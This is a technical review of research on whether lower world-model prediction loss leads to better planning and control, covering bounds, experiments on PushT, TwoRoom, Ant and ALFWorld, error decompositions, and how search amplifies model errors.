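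The condition $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$ is hard to satisfy. At a discount of 0.99, it allows the distance between two nearby states to grow by at most about 1% per step under the policy. A walking robot that can either catch its balance or fall from nearly the same state will violate it. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

They also compared the bound with the real gap in 525 combinations of environment, policy and deliberately perturbed model. The bound held in all of them, as it must, but in the median case it was about 65 times the real gap. In the worst cases, the gap reached 99.9% of the bound. A bound like this can therefore be the best possible and still be a poor forecast of how much a typical error will reduce performance.

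Reward error and dynamics error can shrink at very different rates as training data increases. In an environment made of randomly initialised neural networks, Timor and colleagues found that squared reward error on held-out data fell as $N^{-0.96}$ with the number of samples $N$, while squared dynamics error fell as $N^{-0.11}$. Ten times the data thus cut the squared reward error by a factor of about nine, but the squared dynamics error by only about 22%. They suggest that the rates differ because the reward is a single number and the next state has many. In their linear control problems, however, both errors fell at nearly the same rate, roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

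The kind of reward error matters too. If rewards carry random noise that averages to zero and is independent from step to step, Timor and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, still moves the policy in the right direction on average. The noise only adds variance, which shrinks as the agent averages over more trajectories. A systematic bias in the reward can turn the policy toward the wrong goal, and averaging does not remove it. A trained reward predictor's errors are mostly systematic, since a fixed network makes the same error each time the agent returns to the same state. Two reward signals with the same squared error can therefore affect training differently if one error comes from noisy labels and the other from a consistent mistake.

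## How closely do loss and performance move together in experiments?

The bounds in the previous section allow a model with a low loss to fail, but they don't determine how often this happens in practice. Lambert and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2020. They used Chua and colleagues' method to train 1,000 world models for cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for the half-cheetah. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood the model assigned to recorded transitions.

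"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" measured the likelihood that dynamics models assigned to three datasets. The first contained only expert episodes, with returns above 179 on cartpole and above 10,000 on the half-cheetah. The second came from the agent's own learning, and the third covered the whole space of states and actions, including regions a sensible policy would not visit. On expert data, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though there were many exceptions. This relationship weakened as the data covered more of the space, and the third dataset showed no clear trend.

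This fits the simulation lemma, in which an error counts only in states that the policy visits. A good episode never reaches most of the spread-out states, so errors there have little effect on performance. However, expert data exists only once somebody has solved the task. Part of the trend may also come from failed trials. On the half-cheetah's expert data, the models split into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues trace to early trials in which the half-cheetah got into trouble it could not recover from. Two clusters can produce a correlation even if likelihood is unrelated to performance within each cluster.

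Lambert and colleagues also trained 50 cartpole models of each type on data that covers the whole space, running the controller after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For networks that predict a probability distribution, the reward peaked and then declined, while the loss on held-out data was still falling slowly at epoch 500. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing an earlier one. On data from the agent's own episodes, however, the loss started to rise before the reward fell, which Lambert and colleagues take as a hopeful sign for simple tasks.

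They then searched for a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They started from a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and a log-likelihood of 4.827, and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. They used an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the better ones, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans look alike except around step 25, where a small change in the model has a large effect on control.

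The search found a model with low prediction loss but poor task performance close to one that ordinary training had produced, which is more worrying than a proof that such models exist. But the search was designed to lower task performance, unlike ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

### Continued training on PushT

When Cheung and He continued training LeWorldModel on PushT, as the first section described, the first pass improved both one-step error and planning success. Over the fifteen checkpoints from then on, the correlation between the two was −0.01. Since success started at 90%, the later checkpoints may have had little room to improve. To check, Cheung and He divided the workspace into an 8×8 grid and counted how often the block appears in each cell in the training data. They then grouped the test episodes by the count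 for the cell where the block started.

| Extra passes | Change in one-step error | Success, sparse data | Success, medium | Success, dense data | Success, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80.0% | 90.1% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 85.8% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 94.7% |
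| 5 | −39.7% | 87.5% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 94.7% |

Where the data is sparse, mostly near the edges, success starts at 80%, which leaves room for improvement. Success jumps after the first pass and never gets higher, although the prediction error keeps falling. Cheung and He conclude that the relationship between error and success saturates, and that a ceiling on the task is not the reason.

The results are also compatible with success continuing to rise at the same rate as error falls. The first pass gained 4.4 points of success for a 32% cut in error, or about 0.14 points per percentage point. The other four passes only increased the cut from 32.0% to 39.7%, which at the same rate would add 1.1 points. That is less than the variation expected from chance, which is about two points because each checkpoint's score comes from 150 episodes. In the sparse areas, the same calculation gives an expected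 gain of 2.2 points, while the measured change is a loss of 1.7 points, or two episodes out of 120. Even if we treat the fifteen checkpoints as independent, a correlation of −0.01 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5.

Comparing regions of the workspace gives a clearer result. In a larger evaluation of the released model, success was 18 points higher where the training data is dense than where it is sparse (interval 2 to 39), and the error in predicting the block's position was lower. Sparse data may not be the only reason for the difference, since pushing a block near an edge may also be harder.

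The natural remedy is to train more on the sparse areas. Cheung and He resampled the 200,000 training windows to raise the sparse share from 27.1% to 43.6%, changing nothing else. Success in those areas rose by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +6.0. This isn't much evidence against the loss as a predictor, because the error in the block's position barely changed either. The only improvement was in a secondary measure, the average error over the whole state, which fell by 6.7%.

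Variation between evaluation runs can easily hide effects of a few percentage points. Cheung and He tested the unmodified released models with different planning seeds, which change the planner's random action sequences. Success ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% on TwoRoom (the two-room navigation task) and from 58% to 84% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. Two single runs on Cube could therefore show a 20-point gain with no change to the model. To reduce this problem, Cheung and He used the same planning seeds for every checkpoint and compared the results in pairs.

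With that precaution, five extra passes on TwoRoom cut the one-step error by 93% and changed success by −0.7 points (interval −4.2 to +3.1). On PushT, a 40% cut came with a gain of about five points (interval 1.1 to 8.9). A given percentage cut in error therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in success across tasks. This is unsurprising, since the tasks differ in how many numbers describe the state, how good the model was to begin with, and how much room success had to grow.

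A control experiment in the same paper shows another way to misread a falling loss. When Cheung and He added an objective that trains the encoder to represent physical positions, the one-step error on TwoRoom fell by 92%, but it fell by 93% when they continued training without the new objective. Without the control, they would have credited the objective with an improvement that extra training alone produces.

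### Near and distant goals

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* compares three LeWorldModel checkpoints on TwoRoom. One is the released checkpoint, and the other two are from the reproduction, before and after a correction to how data was fed to the model. The reproduction also needed a fix for a normalisation fault that inflated its validation losses, which a later section covers. The goal is an image from 25 or 100 frames later in a recorded episode. One-step error is again measured relative to assuming that nothing moves.

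| Checkpoint | One-step error | Past frames the model sees | Near goal, 50 steps | Distant goal, 50 steps | Distant goal, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, before correction | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Reproduction, after correction | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, lower error goes with higher success. The evidence is thin, because each cell has only fifty episodes and the best checkpoint differs from each of the other two with a p-value of about 0.06. Another reason for caution is that Cheung and He cut error by 93% on the same task without any gain in success.

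For distant goals, the least accurate model performs best by a wide margin, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (both p-values are below 0.0001). Agents using the two more accurate models travel too far. With 50 steps, they finish on average 123 and 117 units from the goal, compared with 111 for random actions and 41 for the least accurate model. Tripling the number of steps raises the least accurate model's score by 26 points and the others' by only 2 and 6, so a lack of time does not explain their poor performance.

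The paper suggests that a more accurate model separates the scores of candidate plans more sharply, which leads the planner to choose near-maximal pushes, but it doesn't test this. The planning horizon may also contribute. Each plan covers 25 frames, which is usually too short to reach a distant goal. Even with perfect predictions, the planner could only choose the plan whose endpoint is closest to the goal in latent space, and that distance may be a poor guide when the way to the goal leads through a door.

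The number of past frames is a serious confound. The least accurate checkpoint takes one frame as input and the other two take three, so the longer memory could be causing the overshooting. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper shows that a result from one checkpoint may not hold on another. That experiment matched the distances and fixed the analysis in advance. On the reproduction's earlier checkpoint, the planner reached goals in the same room 39 points more often than goals in the other room (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). On the corrected checkpoint, the difference was −6 points and not significant.

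### Less accurate models that train better policies

The models on PushT and TwoRoom serve a planner. In imagination training, a policy can do better with a model that has a higher loss, as Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025), in *PWM*, found for a method that uses the model in an unusual way. Instead of reinforcing actions that turned out well, as DreamerV3 does, PWM differentiates the predicted return with respect to the policy's parameters, through every predicted step. An early action $a_1$ affects a later state $s_H$ only through all the states between them, so for a fixed sequence of actions the chain rule gives

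$$\frac{\partial s_H}{\partial a_1}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})\cdots\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}(s_2,a_2)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(s_1,a_1),$$

where $f$ is the world model. The prediction loss compares the values of $f$ with recorded states. The policy gradient also depends on the slopes of $f$, which the loss doesn't measure directly, and two models with almost the same predictions can have very different slopes.

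Steep slopes make the gradient noisy. Georgiev and colleagues cite a result that the variance of the gradient is proportional to $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^{2H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Over 16 steps, a slope of 1.2 gives about 340 times the variance of a slope of 1. In a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, gradients through learned models had less variance and a better signal-to-noise ratio than gradients through the true dynamics.

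Flat stretches and jumps are also a problem, and they occur wherever things collide. In a toy example, a policy throws a ball toward a wall and adjusts the angle by following the gradient of the distance travelled. The ball sticks to the wall if it hits, so all such throws travel the same distance and the gradient there is zero. A standard network learned the distance function with an error of 0.71, and following its gradient led to a result 16.05 short of the best possible. A network with a smoothing normalisation had a larger error, 1.13, but its result was only 3.47 short. The true function, which has no error, did worst, with a result 16.85 short.

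Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They trained three world models with increasing regularisation, meaning constraints that keep the network smooth. Both the prediction loss and the policy's final reward rose with each increase. Policies trained with the less regularised models learned faster for up to a million steps, but then levelled off at a lower reward.

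They also compared PWM with SHAC, a similar method that differentiates through the true simulator and so has no model error. Across five locomotion tasks, PWM ended with higher rewards overall, although it did poorly on the most complex robot. When they made the contacts in one task stiffer, and so more realistic, SHAC's reward fell by 48% while PWM's stayed about the same.

Georgiev and colleagues describe an inverse correlation between model accuracy and policy performance, which is a broad claim to base on three networks on one robot and a toy problem. But when they pretrained the same architecture for 50,000, 100,000 or 250,000 steps and then trained policies in it on five control tasks, PWM needed the better-trained models to reach a high reward. So a higher loss is harmless, or even useful, if it comes from smoothing the network, but not if it comes from stopping training early. The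 argument about slopes also applies only to methods that differentiate through the model, which DreamerV3's actor and the cross-entropy planner don't do.

### Language-model agents

A language model can play a text game by reading a description of the scene and writing its next action. Some recent methods first train the model to predict what it will observe after an action, on the assumption that better predictions lead to better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training on wrong answers.

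Che and colleagues train a language model with 7 billion parameters as an agent and test it mainly on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. In ordinary prediction training, the model gets a reward of 1 if its predicted observation is close enough in meaning to the true one, and 0 otherwise. In the mismatched version, the target is a real observation from a different moment, so it is usually wrong for the action taken. Another version ignores the prediction and gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. The researchers measured prediction accuracy on 1,200 new transitions, with another language model as the judge, and gave each agent 64 attempts at every task.

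| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Success per attempt without a list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

Training on true observations raises prediction accuracy by 11 points and more than triples the success rate. Training on mismatched observations gives nearly the same success even though it makes predictions much worse than before, so better predictions seem to explain little of the gain. An agent trained on true observations scores 2.8 points higher in success per attempt than one trained on mismatched observations if it can choose from a list of allowed actions, but it does worse if it has to write the action unaided. In ScienceWorld,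 a text game about science experiments, replacing the true observations with mismatched ones cut accuracy from 71.7% to 10.1% and success from 1.7% to 1.1%.

Most of the gain seems to come from changes in how the agent behaves. Without training, 63% of its steps on ALFWorld fail to produce a valid action, even with the list, and it repeats itself on a quarter of its steps. After any of the three kinds of training, failures drop to 14–20% and repetition to about 3% or less. The trained agents also weigh alternatives more often before they act.

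Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the model's predictions for the same input, so a prediction could receive another prediction's reward. With mismatched targets, the shuffling raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6% but lowered success per attempt from 34.6% to 31.7%.

In these agents, the same network learns to predict during training and later writes the actions, without searching through its predictions as a planner does. The result is therefore weak evidence about how accurate a planner's model needs to be, but it does show that accuracy and success can rise together without one causing the other. Che and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment on Rubik's cubes by Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) that supports the original assumption. Training a model to predict the true state of the cube made that state easier to read from the network, and models in which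 it was easier to read gained more from later reinforcement learning.

### Early gains and selection by loss

The best evidence that the loss tracks performance comes from early in training. In *Zhengrong*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a latent world model for 20 epochs on each of four visual control tasks, with two seeds per task, and tested all 160 checkpoints on 300 episodes each. Average success was 51.7% after one epoch, 84.6% after six and 91.3% after eleven, then stayed between 90.5% and 91.3%. In every run, the validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 19 or 20, long after success had levelled off.

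Success rates fluctuate even on the steep part of the curve. In one run on Reacher, a two-jointed arm task, success fell from 72.0% to 40.7% and then rose to 83.3% in consecutive epochs. With 300 episodes per test, chance can't account for swings that large, so one more epoch of training can make an agent much worse even when the overall trend is strongly upward.

Zhang and colleagues also tested selection by validation loss. The selected checkpoints averaged 91.2%, and the final ones 90.8%. This comparison has very little power, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss was the final one in six of the eight runs and the one just before it in the other two. The difference is nine episodes out of 2,400. The best-scoring of the 20 checkpoints beat the selected one by at most three points in any run, and some of that advantage is luck, since the best of 20 noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

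Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of comparisons in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*. To isolate the model's role in planning, they froze 128 candidate plans from the planner's final round at each test state and ran every one in the simulator. They then used each checkpoint to select from these same candidates, whose outcomes were already known. They continued training on six combinations of model and task with three training recipes, giving 18 configurations, and used three seeds for each.

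Prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, by up to 23%, and the choice of plan improved significantly in 7. Plan choice tended to improve more in configurations where error fell more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 on the states that Lu and colleagues used to develop their method and 0.61 on separate test states. These correlations are moderate, and the 18 points are not independent, since each starting model accounts for three of them.

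Prediction error fell by 23% in two of the configurations, but the results were very different. Better predictions closed half of the gap to choosing plans with perfect foresight on PushT, where the model predicts the features of a pretrained image network, but none of it on Cube with LeWorldModel. Training changed the chosen plan in 80% of the Cube states, but the new plan was better in only 13% and worse in 16%, with ties in the rest. Lu and colleagues attribute this to errors that don't affect which plan looks best. The next section discusses that explanation and *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), which tests deliberately corrupted models.

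### Where the relationship holds

Loss and performance usually improve together when a model is still poor and its architecture, task and planner stay the same. Examples include the first extra pass on PushT, the first ten or so epochs in Zhang and colleagues' runs, and the longer pretraining for PWM. Under these conditions, a large drop in loss is reasonable evidence that the agent has improved. It doesn't prove that better predictions caused the improvement, because a network changes in many ways during training, and the random-reward agents improved even though they learned nothing about the environment from their rewards.

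The choice of evaluation data can matter as much as the range. Lambert and colleagues used the same models in all three of their comparisons, and the trend is visible on expert episodes but not on data spread over the whole space. Averaging the loss over states that the agent never visits can hide a relationship on the states it does visit.

Once a model is good, small further drops in loss are a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, although existing tests are too small to show that they are useless. Detecting a difference between success rates of 94% and 95% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes somewhat under 9,000 independent episodes per checkpoint. Cheung and He ran 150, Zhang and colleagues ran 300, and the TwoRoom reproduction used 50. Testing checkpoints on the same episodes reduces the number needed but doesn't remove the variation between training runs, and the studies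 used three, two and one training seeds, respectively.

The relationship between loss and performance is least predictable when the models compared have different designs. Among the eleven models in *$\varepsilon$-WM*, which share a planner, the more accurate ones mostly earned more reward. On Ant and on TwoRoom's distant goals, the ranking by loss is nearly or completely the reverse of the ranking by performance. Each of these reversals involves only three models, which also differ in smoothness on Ant and in the number of past frames they use on TwoRoom. An experiment that varied only accuracy could show whether lower loss itself hurt performance.

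## Why can a model with a lower loss choose worse actions?

World-model loss is an average over every variable the model predicts and every transition in the data, but a planner can choose well if the model simply ranks the candidate actions correctly. A model whose errors add little to the loss but reverse that ranking can therefore lead to worse actions than a model whose larger errors leave the ranking unchanged.

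### Errors on different variables

The models behind the reversals on Ant and TwoRoom differed in more than accuracy. *Not All Errors Matter* avoids that problem by taking a perfect model and adding random errors of a chosen size to chosen variables. Its environment is an 8×8 grid divided by a wall, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on the far side. The state has 12 variables. Six matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour that stays fixed throughout the episode and an object that moves at random.

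The planner uses the model to simulate all 256 sequences of four moves, makes the first move of the best one, and replans from the real state. It scores each predicted end state by the exact value of acting optimally from there. That value depends only on the six relevant variables.

The paper's decision-relevant prediction error is the squared error over a rollout of $H=10$ steps, with a weight $w_j$ on each variable:

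$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j}w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2 .$$

The weights add up to 1 and are zero for the distractions. A relevant variable gets more weight if changing it alone changes the optimal value more, though giving all six relevant variables the same weight worked just as well. Equal weights on all 12 variables give the total error.

Across 55 models, 48 with artificial errors and seven trained networks, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A few of the artificial models show why:

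| Where the added error falls | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Distractions | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Distractions, much larger | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Two models whose total errors differ by 1% have success rates of 97% and 37%. A model with twelve times the error of the failing one plans as well as the perfect model. (Even the perfect model has an error of 0.020, because some of the distractions are random.)

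Small errors on relevant variables can also be harmless. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest cell, so success stays at 97% until the noise added at each step exceeds a tenth of a cell. Success then drops to 85% at a fifth of a cell and 46% at three tenths.

Part of this result follows from the setup, since errors on the distractions can't affect a planner that ignores them. The −0.25 also depends on how much noise the experiment added to the distractions. In the eight models with no added noise, total error rises from 0.020 to 0.138 as success falls from 97% to 37%, and both measures rank the models in the same order. Total error is therefore a good guide to success if the models being compared spread their errors over the variables in similar proportions. That is more likely for checkpoints from one training run than for models with different designs, which may be one reason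 why loss predicts performance better among checkpoints.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a variant of the grid task, the colour decides which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell becomes a hazard that ends the episode with a reward of −1. *Not All Errors Matter* compares a model with noise on the colour to one with equally strong noise on a bit that flips at every step and never matters. The total error is 0.310 for the model with the noisy colour and 0.333 for the other. On the original task, the agent succeeds 97% of the time with either model. On the variant, its success rate drops to 82% with the noisy colour, mostly because it walks into the hazard, but stays at 97% with the noisy bit.

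The model with the slightly lower error is now clearly worse. The paper calls this a reversal of rankings across tasks, although the two models were tied before. No loss on state predictions could have reflected the change, because the models and their predictions stayed the same.

### Rare events

An average over transitions can hide a failure, just as an average over variables can. One network in *Not All Errors Matter* learned from 12,000 transitions produced by random actions, which rarely pick up the key. At the moment of pickup, the variable for carrying the key should jump to 1, but the network predicts 0.19. The door opens in the model only if the value is above 0.5, so no imagined plan gets through it. The planner stays on the near side of the wall and never reaches the goal, although the network's total error is about the same as that of artificial models that succeed 97% of the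 time.

Looking at the error for each variable separately doesn't reveal the problem either. The network's average squared error on the carrying variable is 0.070, compared with 0.080 for a network that plans competently after learning from a mixture of expert and random actions. The failing network has the lower average because pickups are rare in its data. If one transition in a thousand is a pickup, a squared error of 0.67 on it adds only 0.0007 to the average for that variable and 0.00006 to the average over all 12.

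A log-likelihood loss can penalise this kind of confident mistake more heavily, but only if the test data contains pickups. Lambert and colleagues' altered cartpole model may be a related case, since plans made with it went wrong around a single time step.

Decision-relevant error is also an average, and it fails on the trained networks:

| Training loss | Transitions | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
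|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| All variables equal | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| All variables equal | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| All variables equal | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |
| Less weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
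| Relevant variables only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

Both measures rank these seven networks in the same order, which predicts success poorly. The rank correlation with success is +0.43 for both, so networks with more error tended to do slightly better, though seven networks are too few to establish a trend. The network with the lowest error on both measures almost never succeeds. *Not All Errors Matter* attributes this to the network's rollouts drifting away from the states in its training data. Both errors were measured on the actions of the data-collecting policy, but the planner tries other actions, so the measurements could easily miss such drift. The case for decision-relevant error therefore rests on the artificial models.

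Using the measure also requires knowing which variables are relevant. The paper estimated this from data by learning a value function and checking how much it changed when one variable changed. The estimate put around 40% of the weight on distractions, and the resulting error measure had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. Among the artificial models, counting a single distraction as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did not weaken it, but only because the artificial noise affected all six equally.

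### Errors shared by all actions

A planner compares the outcomes of different actions from the same state. If the model makes the same mistake about all of them, the comparison may survive. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate the two kinds of error exactly. Let $K$ candidate action sequences start from one state, with predicted outcomes $p_j$, real outcomes $z_j$ and errors $e_j=p_j-z_j$, and let $\bar e$ be the average of the errors. Writing each error as $\bar e+(e_j-\bar e)$ and averaging the squares gives

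$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert e_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar e\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert e_j-\bar e\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because the deviations $e_j-\bar e$ sum to zero. On the right, $\lVert\bar e\rVert^2$ is the error that all the candidates share, and the remaining sum is the error specific to each action.

Suppose that a point moves along a line toward a goal at 20. Action A would really take it to 10 and action B to 12, so B is better. One model shifts both outcomes to the right, and another gets their average right but swaps their order:

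| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Shared part | Action-specific part | Squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 15 | 17 | 25 | 0 | 25 | B |
| Swapped | 11.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | A |

The swapped model has less than a tenth of the error and makes the wrong choice.

A shared error can still make the model choose the worse action. If the goal is at 13, the shifted model expects A to end 2 away and B to end 4 away, so it picks A, although in reality B ends closer. When candidates are ranked by squared distance to the goal, a shared error $\bar e$ changes the difference in squared distance between candidates $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle\bar e,\,p_i-p_j\rangle$. On a line, this always has some effect. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, the shared error can be nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the candidates differ, in which case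 even a very large error doesn't change their order.

Min and colleagues measured both parts for four kinds of world model, including DreamerV3, on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. For each task, they took 256 starting states, each with 300 candidate action sequences from the final round of LeWorldModel's planner, and ran every candidate in the simulator. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

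They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the action-specific part ranked the candidates better and selected a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more squared error. The other eight were inconclusive on at least one of these comparisons. The most striking case is the model DINO-WM on Reacher, from an earlier sample of 64 starts. Removing the shared part eliminated 92% of the squared error but raised the rank correlation between predicted cost and real outcome only from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the other 8% instead raised it to 0.836.

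Correcting the shared part takes one true average per start, while correcting the action-specific part takes the true deviations of all 300 candidates. It is therefore not very surprising that the second correction improves ranking more, and this doesn't mean that a training method could achieve the same improvement as easily. The split between the two parts also depends on which actions are compared. With four other action sequences per start, the action-specific part made up more than half of the error in 15 of 16 combinations. The candidates in a planner's final round are probably similar to one another, so the model's errors about them probably would be too.

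The result was reversed for LeWorldModel itself on PushT and Reacher, where correcting the shared part of the error gave the better outcome. Neither correction was clearly better on TwoRoom or Cube. These results come from a separate study with 64 starts per task, in which Min and colleagues averaged the 30 best-scoring action sequences and ran the average in the simulator. The two studies used different models, starts and ways of judging a choice, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Min and colleagues also found that the shared error was no closer to perpendicular in the six combinations where it mattered less.

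The split helps explain why planning can improve so little when the loss falls. Over ten epochs of training LeWorldModel on PushT, the total error fell by 82%, but the action-specific part fell by only 22%. The rank correlation between predicted cost and real outcome rose from 0.06 to 0.19. On TwoRoom, the total error fell by 68% and the action-specific part by 30%, and the rank correlation didn't measurably improve.

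Even a lower action-specific error can be misleading. Divide it by the true spread between the actions' outcomes and call the result $Q$. If $g$ is the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, then

$$Q=1+g^2-2gc=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2 .$$

For DreamerV3 on PushT, five model steps ahead, the predicted differences between actions' outcomes were almost exactly the right size ($g=1.00$) but mostly in the wrong direction ($c=0.33$), which gives $Q=1.34$. A model that predicted the same outcome for every action would have scored 1. So when a model predicts the direction of these differences poorly, making them smaller can reduce its squared error without improving its predictions of which action is better.

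On PushT, training LeWorldModel further with ordinary squared error shrank its predicted differences at 20 model steps from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size, and their direction didn't measurably improve. Planning success fell from 89.1% to 82.4%, with an interval for the change of −12.0 to −1.4 points. The shrinking may not have caused this drop, since the extra training also used different data.

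Across 72 training runs, Min and colleagues tried objectives that directly target the action-specific part. On Reacher, one objective reduced $Q$ by 8.4% compared with ordinary training of the same length, but success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. None of their tests in the full planning loop confirmed a benefit over ordinary training. The decomposition explains well how a model with a low loss can choose worse actions, but nobody has yet used it to build a reliably better planner.

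On Cube, the main problem may be that distance in latent space is a poor measure of distance to the goal, which better predictions wouldn't fix. When Min and colleagues scored candidate plans by the latents of their real outcomes, as a perfect predictor would, latent distance to the goal still had almost no correlation with the block's real distance from it (0.03 for LeWorldModel). On PushT, by contrast, using the real outcomes raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.63. This offers another explanation for Lu and colleagues' result on Cube, where a lower prediction error with LeWorldModel didn't improve the choice of plans.

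### Search selects errors

So far the candidate actions have been given, but a planner looks for the action with the best predicted outcome. Good actions score well, and so do actions that the model overrates. Suppose that 300 candidates are equally good and that the model's estimate of each has an independent error from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model is then right on average. But the planner takes the highest estimate, which is the largest of 300 random draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of $n$ such draws, in standard deviations, as

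$$(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4 .$$

For $n=300$ this is 2.88, so the planner overestimates the value of its chosen action by about $2.9\sigma$. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) names this effect and illustrates it with three equally good options, where the overestimate is $0.85\sigma$.

If all the candidates are equally good, the one the planner picks does worse than predicted, but no other choice would have been better. Performance suffers when the planner passes over a better candidate. Suppose one candidate is better than all the others by $2\sigma$. With the same model and the same size of errors, the planner picks that candidate about two times in three when there are ten candidates, but only about one time in five when there are 300, because the model usually overestimates at least one of the other 299 enough to make it look better.

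Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested this on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their planner ranks plans by how close their predicted outcomes are to the goal in the latent space of the model, DINO-WM. When the distance is measured from the plans' actual outcomes, a randomly drawn successful plan is closer to the goal than a randomly drawn failed one 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Whenever the top-ranked plan failed, its actual distance from the goal was greater than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

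Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. The larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of successes fell from 45 to 43. With another model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance (p = 0.21).

Yet more search helps in other settings. On PushT, the same enlargement raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. To find out why plans failed there, Jia and colleagues had the model score a solution they knew to work. In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures, this solution scored better than every candidate the planner had tried. The model's scoring was good enough in those cases, but the planner had missed the right plan. The same was true in 19 of 25 failures on Wall, where an agent has to get through a door.

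The two situations differ in the size of the errors relative to the real differences between candidates. Jia and colleagues showed this by keeping PushT and the planner unchanged and storing the prediction network's numbers at lower precision. DINO-WM ranked a failing candidate above the known solution in 22% of its failures at full precision, 80% at six bits per number, and all of them at three bits.

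A planner can also improve a single plan in steps that follow the gradient of the predicted cost. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a search from 720 states of AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The plans' real error, measured as squared distance to the goal in latent space, was 25.3 at the start, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between real and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Almost all of the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, and the rest of the search mainly found actions whose error the model underestimated.

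The same frozen model ranked recorded action sequences much better than optimised plans. Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded sequences at each of 300 states, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the real outcomes. For eight plans found by long gradient searches, the correlation was −0.03. Some of the difference may arise because the model gives the eight optimised plans nearly equal scores, which leaves little to rank. The plan it selected from the optimised set still had a lower real error than the one it selected from the recordings (24.3 compared with 30.1), because the recorded actions weren't chosen to reach the goal.

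Learned rewards can cause the same problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests a sampling-based planner with a scorer trained on preferences between behaviours. More search lowered the true return on all but one task with this scorer, but maintained or improved it on all but one task with a perfect scorer.

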